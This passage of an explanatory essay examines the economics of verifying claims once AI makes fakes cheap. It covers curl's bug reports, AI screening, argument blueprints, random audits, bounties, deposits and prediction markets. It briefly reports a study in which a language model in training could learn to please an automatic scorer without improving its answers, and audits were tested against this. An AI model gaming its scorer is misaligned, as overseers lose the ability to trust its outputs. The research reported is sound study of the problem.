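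A firm can then face a task that AI does for almost nothing but whose results nobody can afford to check. The model predicts that competition will push firms to use the AI anyway. Catalini told Murray, for *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that the hidden risk builds up like debt.

These predictions depend heavily on the model's definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, such as an automatic test of a program, it is classified in the model as work that machines can do and no longer counts as verification. Verification is therefore scarce human work partly by definition. A proof checker that settles a theorem in seconds would not contradict the model, but it would narrow the range of work the predictions cover. How much work remains in that range is an empirical question.

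The second formula also multiplies the expert's wage by the whole wait for a result, even if she spends most of that time on other work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying she remains responsible for any undetected mistake. This reasoning fits an investor whose money is at stake for years better than a maintainer who runs a test program and moves on.

### Can the same models do the checking?

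Many fakes are easy to expose. A text search can show that a function doesn't exist, and a database lookup can show that a court case doesn't. The models that write false reports can run such checks too. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainers' replies involving AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2026. The curl project uses AI tools to review proposed changes to its code.

Even an imperfect AI screen can help a great deal. In the earlier example, where a true item is worth $500 and a human check costs $50, the channel is worth running until 90% of items are false. If an AI screen that costs $1 an item passes 95% of the true items and rejects 90% of the false ones, and people check only what passes, the channel is worth running until 98.6% of items are false.

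But a forger can buy the same screen and rewrite each fake until it passes. If the screen then rejects only 10% of false items, the channel stops being worth running once about 90.3% of items are false, so the screen adds almost nothing.

The value of AI checking therefore depends on whether practice helps a forger. Forgers can get better with practice at passing a check of whether something sounds right, but a check that requires a working result is harder to game. If curl asks for a program that crashes its software, a reporter whose AI agent keeps trying until it causes a real crash has found a real bug. Stenberg says that producing such a demonstration used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. The crash test may be why AI helped security reports recover, while surveys, which have no equivalent test, remain exposed to fabrication.

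A crash shows that something is wrong, but a person still has to judge whether an attacker could use it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, November 2026) describes 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service reported in curl. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one.

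### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most useful figure would be the full cost of each correct verdict, including people's hours, tracked in the same channel over several generations of AI models. If Ma and Catalini and colleagues are right, that cost will rise or hold steady while fakes multiply, and more channels will close. If checking keeps up, the cost will fall, and the same staff will clear their backlogs. The rough curl figures show a lower cost per vulnerability but a longer working week, so they don't clearly support either prediction.

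That comparison also needs an audit of accepted items, because a journal could appear to check papers efficiently by letting more bad ones through. Specialists would have to re-examine a random sample of accepted papers, and later a sample of rejected ones, since a hurried checker can also reject true claims.

An experiment could test the forger's advantage. A journal or survey company could mix known fakes into its normal submissions, with half the fakes made by forgers who had practised against its AI screen. It would then randomly assign the submissions to people working alone or with the screen. If the screen caught the practised fakes nearly as often as the others, the optimists would have a strong case.

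Another possibility for software is that the supply of old bugs runs out. Stenberg suggests tracking how old each vulnerability is when someone reports it. If AI tools had found nearly all the old flaws, new reports would concern only recent code. When he published curl's figures in 2026, the average age had not begun to fall.

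## Which rules and institutions make true claims cheaper to check?

When curl asks bug reporters for a program that crashes its software, they do much of the checking before anyone at curl reads the report. Other rules also change who does the checking, or discourage many fake claims by checking a few.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants supply checkable material | Every claimant | Good for data and code, indirect for maps of an argument |
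| Random audits with penalties | The journal or funder, and anyone it catches | Economic theory and an experiment on a language model |
| Bounties for finding errors | The sponsor | Long use in software security, a pilot in science |
| Refundable deposits | Anyone whose claim fails | Arithmetic |
| Prediction markets | The sponsor | Moderately accurate forecasts of dozens of replications |

### Asking authors to map the argument

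Journals that require authors to deposit data and code have made papers much easier to reproduce. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a graph in which boxes hold the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and arrows show which boxes support or contradict others.

In the study of breakfast and school marks, one box would hold the claim that breakfast improves marks, another the evidence that pupils who ate breakfast scored higher, and a third the assumption that the two groups were otherwise alike. The evidence supports the claim only if the assumption holds, so the author joins the evidence and the assumption in a "synthesis" box and draws one arrow from it to the claim. A reviewer who suspects that richer parents also pay for tutors attaches a "risk" box to the claim. The author must then answer it or stop marking the claim as supported.

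Ma borrowed the idea from mathematicians who use Lean. They split a long proof into a graph of small results so that many people can work on it at once, and Lean's kernel checks whether each result is proved. A blueprint has no kernel, so a claim marked "supported" is only supported in the author's opinion. Simple fixed rules can still flag a claim with no support, or claims that support one another in a circle.

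An AI reviewer may be a poor substitute for those rules. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer found nearly every defect that researchers had planted in small argument graphs, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct graphs. At that rate, if 5% of graphs had a defect, about two thirds of its objections would be wrong.

The author has to draw the blueprint's graph. If that takes ten hours and saves each careful reader two, the time is recovered after five readers. If only three referees ever check the paper, the graph takes four more hours than it saves. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the drawing, but forgers can use agents to draw graphs too. Ma accepts this and claims only that a graph makes inconsistencies easier to spot. Journals that require blueprints might not save their referees any time, and nobody has yet measured whether referees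 work faster with them.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious version, a package that contains the claims, code, raw results and failed experiments. With it, AI agents answered 93.7% of questions about machine learning research correctly, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code. They succeeded at 64.4% of reproduction tasks, up from 57.4%. The package also stores results separately, so a checker can hide them from an agent that might copy them. To spare researchers the paperwork, a program compiles the package from their conversations with a coding agent, so this method works only for research done with such an agent.

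Records of how research was done may help people check it more than a clearer argument would. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in AI-produced research, half of it sound and half flawed. They were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time with files from the research process.

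### Checking a few claims at random

Even good records help only if somebody checks them. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) shows when checking is worth paying for. In one reading of the model, only the policyholder knows the size of a loss unless someone pays for an inspection. If the insurer inspects every claim, covering small losses isn't worth the cost of inspecting them, which explains why policies have deductibles.

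Townsend then showed that random inspections can be better still. If guaranteed inspection makes lying much worse than telling the truth, the insurer can inspect slightly less often and still deter lying. The worse the outcome for a liar who gets caught, the fewer inspections the insurer needs.

The same reasoning gives a journal its audit rate. Suppose a fake paper earns its author g. The journal audits a share a of papers, and an audit catches a fake with probability q. An author who gets caught loses g and pays a penalty F, so

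expected gain from faking = g − a × q × (g + F)

The gain disappears when

a = g/(q × (g + F))

If g is $1,000, F is $19,000 and detection is perfect, the journal has to audit 5% of papers. If an audit catches only half of the fakes, it has to audit 10%.

AI checks make each audit cheaper but may also change q, the chance that an audit catches a fake. A 13-day human check costs about $8,000, so auditing 5% of papers at random costs about $400 per submission and catches 5% of fakes if the check never misses one. The agents that tried alternative analyses cost a median of $56 a paper. If they caught half of the fakes they checked, auditing 10% of papers would catch the same share for about $5.60 per submission.

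However, if q is below 5% in this example, the required audit rate is above 100%, so even checking every paper would not deter fakes. A forger who can run the journal's AI check before submitting could push q that low. Auditors can make this harder by asking for evidence that is hard for a forger to prepare in advance, such as original questionnaires or tissue samples.

AI also raises the required audit rate by making fakes cheaper. If a fake used to take $800 of work, its author would gain only $200, and auditing 1% of papers was enough. Once the work costs almost nothing, the rate has to be 5%.

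The number of papers matters too. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers with a fixed amount of attention and finds that the share of papers they verify falls towards zero as writing becomes effortless. A journal with a budget for 500 audits can check 5% of 10,000 papers but only 2.5% of 20,000. At the lower rate, faking becomes worthwhile again, which attracts more fakes. A small submission fee would avoid this because the audit budget would grow with the number of papers.

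Under the formula, a large penalty applied rarely is equivalent to a small one applied often. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this on a language model in training, which could learn to please an automatic scorer without giving better answers. With the expected penalty held equal, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Severe audits of 2% of answers worked barely better than no audits. People may respond differently from a model in training, but criminologists have long argued that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does.

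### Who gets punished

Severe penalties are also riskier for honest people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are fake, and the journal audits 5% of them at random. If its audits catch every fake but wrongly accuse 2% of the honest authors audited, it will punish about five forgers and ten innocent people. If fewer people then fake papers, the innocent share of those punished will rise.

A second, more careful review would catch most of these mistakes. At $8,000 each, reviewing all 15 cases would cost $120,000, or $12 per submission. The reviewers would also need to separate fraud from honest error. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) describes the audit of a 2014 paper by LaCour and Green, which relied on a survey that had not taken place. The reported starting scores almost exactly matched those of an older survey, and the later scores lacked the usual clusters at 0, 50 and 100. Carelessness could hardly explain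 both. A mislabelled variable should lead to a correction and no penalty, or researchers will have a reason to hide their mistakes and their data.

A penalty also requires an identifiable person to penalize. If F is zero, as on a website where anyone can open a new account after a ban, the formula gives an audit rate of 1/q, so even a perfect check has to cover every item. Names alone may not be enough in science, since Ma cites AI-generated articles published under the names of researchers who had not written them. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would make it harder for whistleblowers to stay anonymous and for people without a university address to submit papers.

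Checkers may also have an incentive to judge papers dishonestly. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a study of collusion and sabotage in peer review, simulates a conference where all the reviewers also submit papers in their own area and only the top 27% get in. A reviewer can benefit by marking down a rival or trading favours with a friend. A journal that audits its own papers is instead tempted to overlook fakes, since it published them.

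Journals could choose both the papers and the auditors by public lottery, then have strangers repeat some of the audits. The share to repeat is the bribe divided by the total a caught auditor would lose. If an author offers $1,000 to overlook a fake, for example, an auditor caught accepting it might lose the bribe and $49,000 of future income. Repeating 2% of the audits would then be enough to cancel the expected gain from the bribe, provided the repeat always exposes the auditor.

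Random audits can also reveal how common a problem is, unlike audits prompted by suspicion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes them for AI companies, to check whether staff still understand the research their AI systems produce. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

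### Paying people who find errors

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to look for mistakes. The best-known one in science is ERROR, which is based at the University of Bern, began in 2024 and plans to check more than 100 influential papers over four years. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*, reviewers receive at least $285 if they find nothing, more than $1,000 if they find significant errors, and a further $2,835 if their work leads to a recommendation to retract the paper.

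ERROR also pays authors. The psychologist Malte Elson, who helped found it, says in a *Nature* article quoted on Slashdot that they receive 250 Swiss francs for preparing their files and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

A clean paper therefore costs ERROR up to about 1,500 francs, or $1,650, plus the cost of running the programme. In the Institute for Progress's model, checking a typical paper saves about $12,000 of wasted research. That would return about $7 per dollar if ERROR's reviewers catch as much as the teams that spent 13 days on each paper. ERROR's pay covers less than two days at $600 a day, so its reviewers may catch less. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that estimating the project's real benefit-to-cost ratio is still one of its main goals.

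ERROR examines only papers whose authors agree. This protects authors from hostile checkers, but those who know that a check would expose problems in their data can refuse. The programme is therefore much better suited to finding honest errors than fraud. It may also make mistakes less shameful. Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel, who were among its first participants, argue in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that science should remove the stigma from mistakes.

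The main cost of an open bounty is sorting valid claims from invalid ones. Sophos, a security company that offers rewards of up to $80,000, says in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that valid reports have always been a fairly small share of the total and that AI has made the problem much worse.

AI can filter out some invalid work before people review it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI screen for mathematical solutions, which must keep nearly all of the valid ones. One step proposes specific errors, and another judges whether each error is real and serious, which is easier than judging a whole solution at once. The method left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than a vote among repeated AI verdicts did, or 57% fewer after extra training.

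The gain was smaller on research-level problems. With GPT-5 mini, and with at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, the new method rejected 60% of the invalid ones and voting rejected 43%. If one solution in ten is valid, an expert would read about 4.8 solutions to find each valid one with the new method, 6.4 with voting and 10 with no screen. The tests used mathematics problems, so bug reports may be harder or easier to sort.

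### Refundable deposits

A sponsor could instead ask for a deposit and return it if the claim holds up. The average report to curl in 2025 had an expected reward of $55. Suppose each reporter had also put down a deposit D and lost it if curl rejected the report, as it did about 95% of the time. The average reporter would have made no profit when

$55 = 0.95 × D

which gives a deposit of about $58. A skilled reporter with a 50% chance of earning the usual $1,100 would still expect to gain $521.

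Nobody has tested these numbers on curl, which ended its rewards instead of requiring a deposit. A deposit also wouldn't deter people who wrongly believe a chatbot's report, unless the risk of losing $58 made them check it first.

Deposits can shut newcomers out. A student may not be able to spare $58, and a first-time reporter has no good way to judge the odds of losing the deposit. Waiving it for a first report would help the student, but also a spammer with a hundred new accounts. A project could instead refund anyone who made a reasonable mistake, but somebody would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

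### Betting on which findings will hold up

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, such as a study replicating. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders together think the chance is about 70%.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave each trader $50 to bet on whether well-known psychology studies would replicate (*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*). The stakes came to about $200 per study, far less than the $8,600 it would cost to survey 780 people. The traders expected 70% of the studies to replicate, but only 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Earlier markets had a pooled correlation of 0.58 and were also too optimistic, by 14 percentage points.

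The two groups of human forecasters in SCORE had similar success rates, 76% and 78%, but these were the best results from several scoring methods. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports medians of 73% for the group that used markets and 68% for the group that used structured discussion. Both groups assessed 3,000 papers, but only 37 replications were available to test their forecasts. If a market is right 73% of the time about both true and false claims, a favourable forecast raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 73%. In the earlier calculation, a successful replication raised it to about 96%.

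Cheaper methods may forecast as well as prediction markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared markets with a simple power calculation on 70 studies. The calculation had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Automated forecasts have improved too. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition in which no team beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second and eight of 15 did in the third. In the third round, 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. The forecasts are useful for deciding which studies to replicate first, but too weak to replace the replications.

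An ordinary market also needs somebody to settle the bets. One solution is to replicate only a random sample of the claims. If one claim in 20 is replicated, and its contracts pay 20 times as much, traders expect the same reward as if every claim were tested, but the sponsor pays for only 5% of the replications.

Some claims will never be settled, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for these. Traders give their probabilities one at a time, and after each one the market closes with some fixed chance. The last few traders get a flat fee. For everyone else, the final trader's probability r stands in for the truth. A trader who moves the forecast from p to s receives

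r × ln(s/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. A trader who only repeats the previous forecast gets nothing. The final trader has seen every earlier forecast and also has information of their own, so traders do best by reporting what they believe, as long as they expect the others to do so too.

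The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have independent information once the truth is fixed. There is little evidence from practice, and Srinivasan and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with related methods. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on replications that organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so the result does not show that a market can settle itself. If the traders all ask the same chatbot, the market will probably settle near the chatbot's answer, even if that answer is wrong.
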